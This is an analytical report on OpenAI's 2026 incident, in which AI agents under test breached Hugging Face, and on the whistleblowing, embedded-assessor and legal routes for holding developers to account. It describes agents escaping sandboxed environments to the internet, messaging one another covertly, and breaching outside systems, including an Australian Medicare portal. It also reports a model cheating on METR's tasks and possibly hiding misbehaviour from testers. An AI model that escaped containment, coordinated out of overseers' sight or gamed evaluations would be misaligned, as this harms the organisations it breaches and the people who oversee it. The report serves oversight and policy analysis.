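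The break-in at Hugging Face began as a test that the Preparedness Framework calls for. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Most of the public facts come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which covers dates in detail but has less information about who made which decisions.

On May 12, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal system. By May 26, some had reached the internet from environments that should have kept them offline. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time.

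The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to act if it finds "reasonable evidence" that safeguards aren't working as expected. It must check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has not identified the team that noticed them, and the public doesn't know whether that team told the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

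Two days after agents got online, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. The framework lists among its security measures that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited outbound network access. This accurately described the design, and its writers may not have known about the incident. But the containment had already failed, so a reader would have been wrong to take the statement as evidence that it worked.

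### The advice on June 27 and the restart on July 7

On June 27 a security tool flagged activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using the internal system to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The same rule on failing safeguards applied more clearly than in May because this was at least the second warning. However, the framework doesn't specify when on-call staff should stop a test or alert the SAG, so the June advice was partly a failure of judgement and partly the result of a gap in the rules. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasoning, and it is unclear whether the staff knew about the events in May.

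The internal system crashed late on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline. OpenAI then rebuilt the system, withdrew the access the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6. It restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by July 8.

The restart is the hardest decision to defend. The framework requires strong security controls around models with High cyber ability, and OpenAI had just learned that its controls had failed. OpenAI made real repairs, but it treated the problem as a software flaw. The agents were still trying to get out, and they found another way. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. The public doesn't know who approved the restart, or whether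 anyone with the power to refuse it was asked.

### The disclosures of July 16 and 21

Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private collections of code. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 agents took part in the attack.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Another alarm on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to look more closely at the tests. They found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison's account of a talk OpenAI gave in August, they then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials because the attacker had used them.

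OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that its models were probably responsible for the attack, and it told the public on July 21. Tom's Hardware counted ten days between the attack and the warning, though OpenAI's dates put it at nine. OpenAI didn't know for almost all of that time and disclosed the incident promptly once it did, so the main failure was in monitoring.

The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to monitor for safety incidents, investigate them and report them where the law requires. But OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". That is reassuring about OpenAI's motives, but a safety framework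 is also supposed to guard against accidents.

OpenAI shut down the research model that had done most of the damage, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. On July 24 the company promised "a technical report of our learnings for everyone" after a review overseen by the SSC. It set no deadline, but it published the report before it released Astra.

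### The pause in August

Astra was a separate model from the one that led the attack, though it belongs to the same family as another model that misbehaved in July. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. By that practice, the instruction to halt development applied from August 7.

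OpenAI took milder steps with its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development, expand its tests, and pause internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, but others had continued or resumed under the new rules.

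Whether OpenAI complied depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI described new ones. It isolated risky work from the internet more strictly and extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by about 20%.

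Not For Private Gain, however, argues that OpenAI was improvising these measures "at the moment of need". The company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it didn't. Without a written Critical standard, outsiders can't judge whether the new safeguards are adequate. The coalition's argument is stronger, although OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update, not that it was obliged to.

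The dates also raise doubt about whether the framework caused the pause. The August 18 post describes the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it must have started by August 4, three days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The break-in would then explain the start of the pause better than the framework does.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. Ten days earlier, it had said it wanted more evidence of good behaviour before going ahead. It hadn't said how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't tell whether ten days was long enough for a careful check.

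### Astra's rating and release

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen protections against malicious users and against the model acting without permission.

OpenAI planned to give a small group of "alpha testers" Astra's full cyber abilities and everyone else a version with more safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. A company that accepts complaints from paying customers is probably taking its safeguards seriously. But Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI was courting customers for cyber defence, which it regarded as a critical source of revenue, so limiting access to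 the strongest version also suited its business.

The framework allows this release, because OpenAI may release a model rated Critical once it decides that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The SAG's recommendation on Astra is not public, and neither is any request from the SSC for a delay. The two delays that the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, described in court came before May, so neither concerned Astra's release in the autumn.

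The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face seems to have come very close to Critical ability, several weeks before the rating of Astra. One definition of Critical is that a model can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's technical report concludes that its agents found unknown flaws and successfully attacked "hardened production environments". OpenAI could answer that hundreds of agents worked together over many days, and that the definition concerns what one model can do. Still, OpenAI promises in its framework to publish results only for "major deployments", so a model it never meant to release could reach Critical without the public learning of it.

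### The missing revision and the disputed team

In the August 18 post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No new version appears to be public as of early December. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists posts from October 7 to November 9, including updated rules for how its models should behave and a tool called Control Room for stopping AI workloads, but no revised framework. The April 2025 version therefore still seems to be in force, more than 19 months after it was published.

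The closest thing to a revision is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 18 post that sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the main measures: training takes place offline, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

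The automatic stop is the most important of these. In June, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test but advised against doing so, so a faster way to stop it would have made no difference. A rule that stops the work without anyone's advice might have prevented the break-in, provided that the monitors noticed. But OpenAI described the new measures in a post, and it can change them without announcing a policy change. It would be easier to hold OpenAI to them if it added them to the framework.

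It is also unclear who looks after the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded in July its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. OpenAI's head of safety systems also announced his departure a few days before the attack on Hugging Face.

Neither change would violate the framework, which gives the important judgements to the SAG. But the SAG relies on reports that other people prepare. OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by naming the staff who wrote the capabilities report for Astra and the person they answer to.

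### Nineteen incidents and the Medicare breach

In September 2026 OpenAI set up a process for publishing cases in which its agents had misbehaved. By October 16 it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The public therefore learned of a typical case three to five months after it happened.

In one of the June incidents, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

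How much of the delay was in reporting depends on when OpenAI found the Medicare breach. It may have found it only after the attack on Hugging Face, when it searched the records of millions of past runs for similar behaviour. In that case, it was slow to notice the breach but may have reported it fairly quickly. If it knew in June, it withheld the news from a foreign government for about three months.

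OpenAI's written commitments did little to help Australia. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI considers whether the law requires a report and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". That clause names no recipient and sets no deadline, so it fails two of the six questions. The plan in the technical report mentions telling affected parties "where appropriate", which is hardly better. A promise to notify the owner of any system an agent enters, within a fixed number of days after OpenAI finds out, would be simple to write and check.

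The 19 cases shouldn't be used to rank OpenAI against its competitors, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also entered other organisations' systems without permission, though it describes OpenAI's case as the most serious.

### Did the framework fail?

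Not For Private Gain argues that the framework isn't serving its purpose, because OpenAI promised to update it in response to a serious incident instead of beforehand. The events from May to July support this view. OpenAI had several chances to stop, and there is no public sign that the framework influenced any of those decisions. The framework concentrates on what happens when a model is ready for release or use, but the danger came from a test. This omission is serious because the framework itself requires such tests and calls for models with few refusals.

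OpenAI's defenders can point out that the company then rated its own model at the highest level of danger, published the rating, and accepted delays and extra costs. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of the model's cyber abilities. Altman told the United Nations Security Council on September 23 that "we have unilaterally slowed down in the past" and that the company would do so again, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. OpenAI has also said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

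OpenAI did slow down, and a company that cared only about speed would have found a way to rate Astra as High. But it is hard to credit the framework with all of the slowdown. By August, OpenAI had just hacked another company by accident, journalists and rivals were asking questions, and a careless release would have been unusually embarrassing. Almost any company in that position would have slowed down for a few weeks, even without a written policy.

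The evidence best supports a limited conclusion. The framework gave OpenAI a threshold that it applied honestly to Astra, and it gave outsiders a text to compare with the company's conduct. It did not make OpenAI stop when its safeguards were visibly failing, and when the framework required a halt, OpenAI treated this as a requirement to slow down. A cleaner test would be a Critical rating in a calmer year, perhaps for AI that speeds up AI research, where the framework also requires a halt and OpenAI would lose far more by stopping.

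## Obtain evidence from employees and outside assessors

OpenAI's published documents don't explain why its on-call staff let a hacking test continue in June 2026, or who approved the restart in July. The people who were there presumably know, and an outsider with access to OpenAI's internal messages could find out. Insiders also supplied some of the best evidence on OpenAI's other promises, including Zico Kolter's testimony about the SSC and Jan Leike's complaint about computing power. But employees may fear for their jobs or savings, and outside assessors usually need the developer's permission to investigate and to publish.

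### What OpenAI's leavers had to sign

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned if they kept their right to criticise the company. According to a departure letter published by Vox, employees with vested units, a form of equity, were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep those units. The release included a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, and signers could not reveal that the promise existed. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

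Altman apologised after Vox exposed the terms, and said he hadn't known about the threat to equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then found both men's signatures on company documents that complicated their accounts. Executives do sign papers without reading every clause, but that excuse is weaker for Kwon because the letter that came with OpenAI's *General Release* has a signature block for him as general counsel, the company's top lawyer.

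OpenAI withdrew the threat that month and released former employees from the promise unless it bound both sides. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. The silence of former employees before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had nothing to report.

The agreements may also have kept information from regulators. According to Longterm Wiki, a US senator's August 2024 letter to Altman cited a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted what employees could tell the government.

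### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

They asked AI companies to:

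- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from retaliating against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed and could be wrong about that or reveal something useful to an attacker. The signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. They argued that a company without one can't reasonably expect its employees to keep quiet.

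### Two policies on raising concerns

OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, calls it the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind from a leading AI company. AIWI disclosed that it had discussed the policy with OpenAI's leadership. It found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs. Anthropic has released a narrower whistleblowing policy, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had set out the main terms of the whistleblowing policy in the October 2024 version of that framework.

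The table compares those terms with OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for OpenAI | Staff, with some protection for candidates and former employees |
| What they may report | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's AI could cause harm | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
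| Whom they can tell inside | Managers, the compliance team, or an anonymous line that the compliance team runs | The officer responsible for the policy, anonymously, or a director if the report concerns that officer |
| Whom they can tell outside | Any public authority, without telling OpenAI first | No named authority, but a non-disparagement clause may not stop them raising safety concerns publicly |
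| Retaliation | Forbidden, including subtle forms such as isolating someone | A promise to protect people who report |

OpenAI's policy covers more subjects and is clearer about outside authorities. Its wording has also improved. In its earlier policy, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it "does not prohibit" reports to government agencies. In the new one, it tells employees they are "always free" to report to outside authorities, and adds Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline to the listed options.

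The policy is weaker on what happens next. For misconduct, OpenAI gathers documents, interviews people and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says isn't a formal investigation. An intentional breach of a safety policy counts as misconduct, but the policy also lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as a safety concern. So an engineer who thinks colleagues carelessly let a dangerous test continue might be told only that the right people were in charge.

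The policy also gives employees no direct route to the SSC. The compliance team decides whether to pass a concern on to the committee, which matters because nobody has shown that the committee heard about the warning signs in May and June 2026.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI fired three researchers around the start of October 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It accused them of breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI did not name the organisation, and the researchers did not comment publicly. One of them says he was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

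A member of Congress said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, said that California protects employees who report to the government or inside their company. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to a private safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. OpenAI's policy doesn't protect such disclosures either, and lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. Its European appendix offers slightly more protection, because EU law can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act or when the danger is imminent.

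*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for AI whistleblowers, treats the firings as evidence that self-policing is risky. It is too early to say whether OpenAI punished a warning or a serious security breach without knowing what the three fired employees shared. Either way, other employees have learned that taking a concern to an outside safety group is risky unless OpenAI has approved the contact.

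### Why assessors want to work inside

Developers have usually given outside testers a finished model shortly before release. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how inconclusive such testing can be. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need for them. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's misbehaviour, but warned that a successor that seemed better behaved might only be better at hiding its misbehaviour, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

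Another weakness of that evaluation was that OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but it told readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. This is hard to dispute, since the model that did most of the damage was a research model. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, which an outsider can't test by prompting a model.

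Short visits have produced useful results. METR lists a three-week exercise at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, in which one or two outsiders found several new weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, six days inside the company, and critics complained about the limited time and access.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessments

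An embedded assessor is an outside researcher who checks a developer's safety work from inside the company. On September 12, 2026, soon after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. In November, OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Notable term |
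|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, for six people over four months | Will publish two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal workings, through Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | Saved versions of the model, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run |
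| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models and their written reasoning, for six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI chose capable groups to study these serious questions, but their access falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised no more than to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI could still keep Altman's pledge, since it expects to deepen the relationships over time and Transluce intends to return with broader access in early 2027.

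Goodfire's work is useful but the weakest public evidence, because its main audience is inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Talking to staff and settling disputes

The rules on interviews are the most restrictive part of the programme. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have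 no established standards yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirmed it in writing. Otherwise, it could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

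The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it works badly for information the company would rather not confirm. It may also discourage candour, because when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a statement, managers may be able to guess who made it, especially if only a few people had permission to talk.

Transluce has a better arrangement for disputes. It can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC, and it can also raise concerns directly with the SSC. The SSC will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because it gives the SSC evidence that OpenAI's managers did not write.

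OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which presumably restrict moves between an assessor and the company. OpenAI must approve each person from Transluce who takes part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Some vetting is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but it also lets OpenAI turn away critics. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declines, and it should also report any staff OpenAI rejects.

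### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's programme has already produced a substantial assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

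METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. One input was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Including other developers' models lowered that figure to 1.4. METR published both numbers and two explanations for the difference, so readers can judge this part of the evidence themselves.

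Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR also compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement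 was accurate by that measure, but it was more reassuring than the private report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic made a declaration about its threshold soon afterward. The timing doesn't prove that METR's review caused the declaration, but nobody could have compared the two from the public report alone.

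### Four questions about an assessor's independence

Readers can judge an assessor's independence by asking who pays, who sets the scope, who can block publication, and what readers learn about anything removed. The comparison below uses Transluce's terms for OpenAI because they are detailed and public.

| Question | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | No fee, but OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace | No fee, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
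| Who sets the scope? | The two agreed it, and OpenAI decides on any further access | METR had broad access, but Anthropic controlled it |
| Who can block publication? | OpenAI can request redactions, and the agreement bars results on internal-only models | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
| What do readers learn about removals? | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | That Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence, with descriptions of the important gaps |

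Both arrangements do reasonably well on financial independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's fees. But METR may still depend on developers to some extent, since it uses the access and free model use they provide for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

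Both developers keep much of the control over access and publication. OpenAI's ban on internal-only results is the more worrying restriction, because it would cover a model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's redactions withheld more evidence from readers in this case, but METR was still free to report an uncomfortable conclusion. OpenAI's programme can't yet be judged by its results, because Transluce's six weeks won't end until around mid-January.

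Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and holds only powers that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest.

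The objection about power is the strongest. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, can't send its supervisors home. The objection about closeness is weaker, because METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it concluded that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk (METR, 2026).

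### Why developers keep evidence secret

Anthropic says it keeps some information from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive. It described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better argument than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, publishing how to do it could increase the danger. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell why Anthropic removed a particular fact.

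METR accepts that developers may review reports for sensitive details, since they would share less if everything they showed an assessor became public. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that other companies could learn from it and scientists with no stake in faster development could challenge the conclusions. Publication also makes it easier to tell a rigorous assessor from a friendly one. She concedes that some redactions are unavoidable, and her own team didn't publish its prompts or code.

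Her argument is especially strong for the Anthropic assessment, because METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader might trust METR to report a number honestly and still want a second opinion on what it means. Anthropic could let a few outside scientists read the full report in confidence, or publish the removed figures once they are too old to help a competitor. OpenAI has since released data on how well its models predicted text over time, which Mowshowitz calls an excellent sign. The release makes it harder to argue that every measure of a developer's progress must stay secret.

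## Find out which regulators and courts can act

OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo Research may interview, and Anthropic removed most of METR's strongest evidence. A regulator with subpoena power can demand testimony and documents without the company's permission, and a court can order a company to change its conduct. But each regulator or court can enforce only some promises, and most act only after something has gone wrong.

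| Body | What it can enforce | What triggers action | Most it can impose | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware, under charity law | The nonprofit's purpose and the restructuring agreements | A notice from OpenAI, a complaint or their own inquiry | Court orders, such as removing directors or returning assets | Obtained about twenty conditions in October 2025 |
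| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and honest statements about risk | A breach of any of these duties | $1 million per violation | Declined to say whether it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex |
| State attorneys general, under consumer and nuisance law | Public statements, and conduct that endangers the public | A misleading statement or a public danger | Injunctions, plus a penalty for each violation | Florida and California have sued OpenAI |
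| European Commission | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | A breach, or a warning from its scientific panel | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Gained the power to fine in August 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Honest and fair treatment of consumers | Its own investigation | Orders on future conduct, with penalties for breaking them | Demanded documents and testimony in October 2026 |
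| Courts, in suits by founders or donors | Conditions attached to gifts | A lawsuit filed in time | Damages and changes to the company's structure | Dismissed Elon Musk's claims in May 2026 |
| Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Statements in a listing prospectus | A false statement that matters to investors | Compensation up to the offering price | Ten states have asked the SEC to examine Altman's dealings |

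### Attorneys general and charitable assets

A state attorney general can sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose or diverting its money, which members of the public generally can't do.

This power is strongest when a charity needs an official's consent, because it then has to listen to the official's other concerns too. In September 2025, while OpenAI was waiting to restructure, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware wrote to its board that the plan "is subject to review". Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2025) note in *Too Much Chatter?* that the letter also raised chatbots' inappropriate conversations with children and news reports linking such conversations to suicides. These concerns have little to do with who owns OpenAI's shares.

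The two officials gave up most of that leverage when the deal closed, and now have to enforce the terms they got in return. Not For Private Gain argues that the decisions leading to the Hugging Face attack fell within "the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived the restructuring", so the nonprofit must answer for them. If either state agreed, it would probably ask a judge to order compliance, because charity law is enforced mainly through court orders rather than fines.

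### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026. He served an investigative subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on November 16.

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI has not yet answered these allegations at trial.

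The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53 or charity law. The general laws have practical advantages for the state. Bonta can show unfair competition by relying on statements that were likely to mislead people. To enforce the rule that OpenAI's directors consider only the mission, he would have to prove what they considered. The penalty for unfair competition is at most $2,500 per violation, but a court may count one misleading statement as many violations if it reached many people, and 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. Under the general laws, a court can also order OpenAI to stop a dangerous practice, whereas SB 53 provides only penalties when a developer breaks its safety framework.

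The suit could still help enforce the restructuring agreements. Both sides in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from each other, and the Foundation is a defendant. Bonta's lawyers may therefore obtain the minutes and emails that would show whether money influenced a decision about safety.

They haven't had much success so far. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It did admit to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, but the subpoenas and the investigation still produced a number that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily.

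OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He is right that other developers' agents have also broken into systems, which is a good argument for industry-wide rules, but it doesn't refute the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

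Other states don't need a special agreement with OpenAI to act. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a demand by 15 states on August 3, and Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. Florida had sued in June, before the attack, over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. Florida is also suing Altman personally.

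### What SB 53 requires

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, and the new law took effect in January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers.

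The computing threshold excludes many well-known models. IBM has more than enough revenue, but it trained an 8-billion-parameter Granite model on 12 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took:

6 × 8 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²³ operations

This is about 1/170 of the threshold, so the company with the highest transparency score would owe nothing under SB 53 for that model.

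A large frontier developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days
- publish a report with each new frontier model, no later than its release, that summarises the risk tests and the role of outside testers
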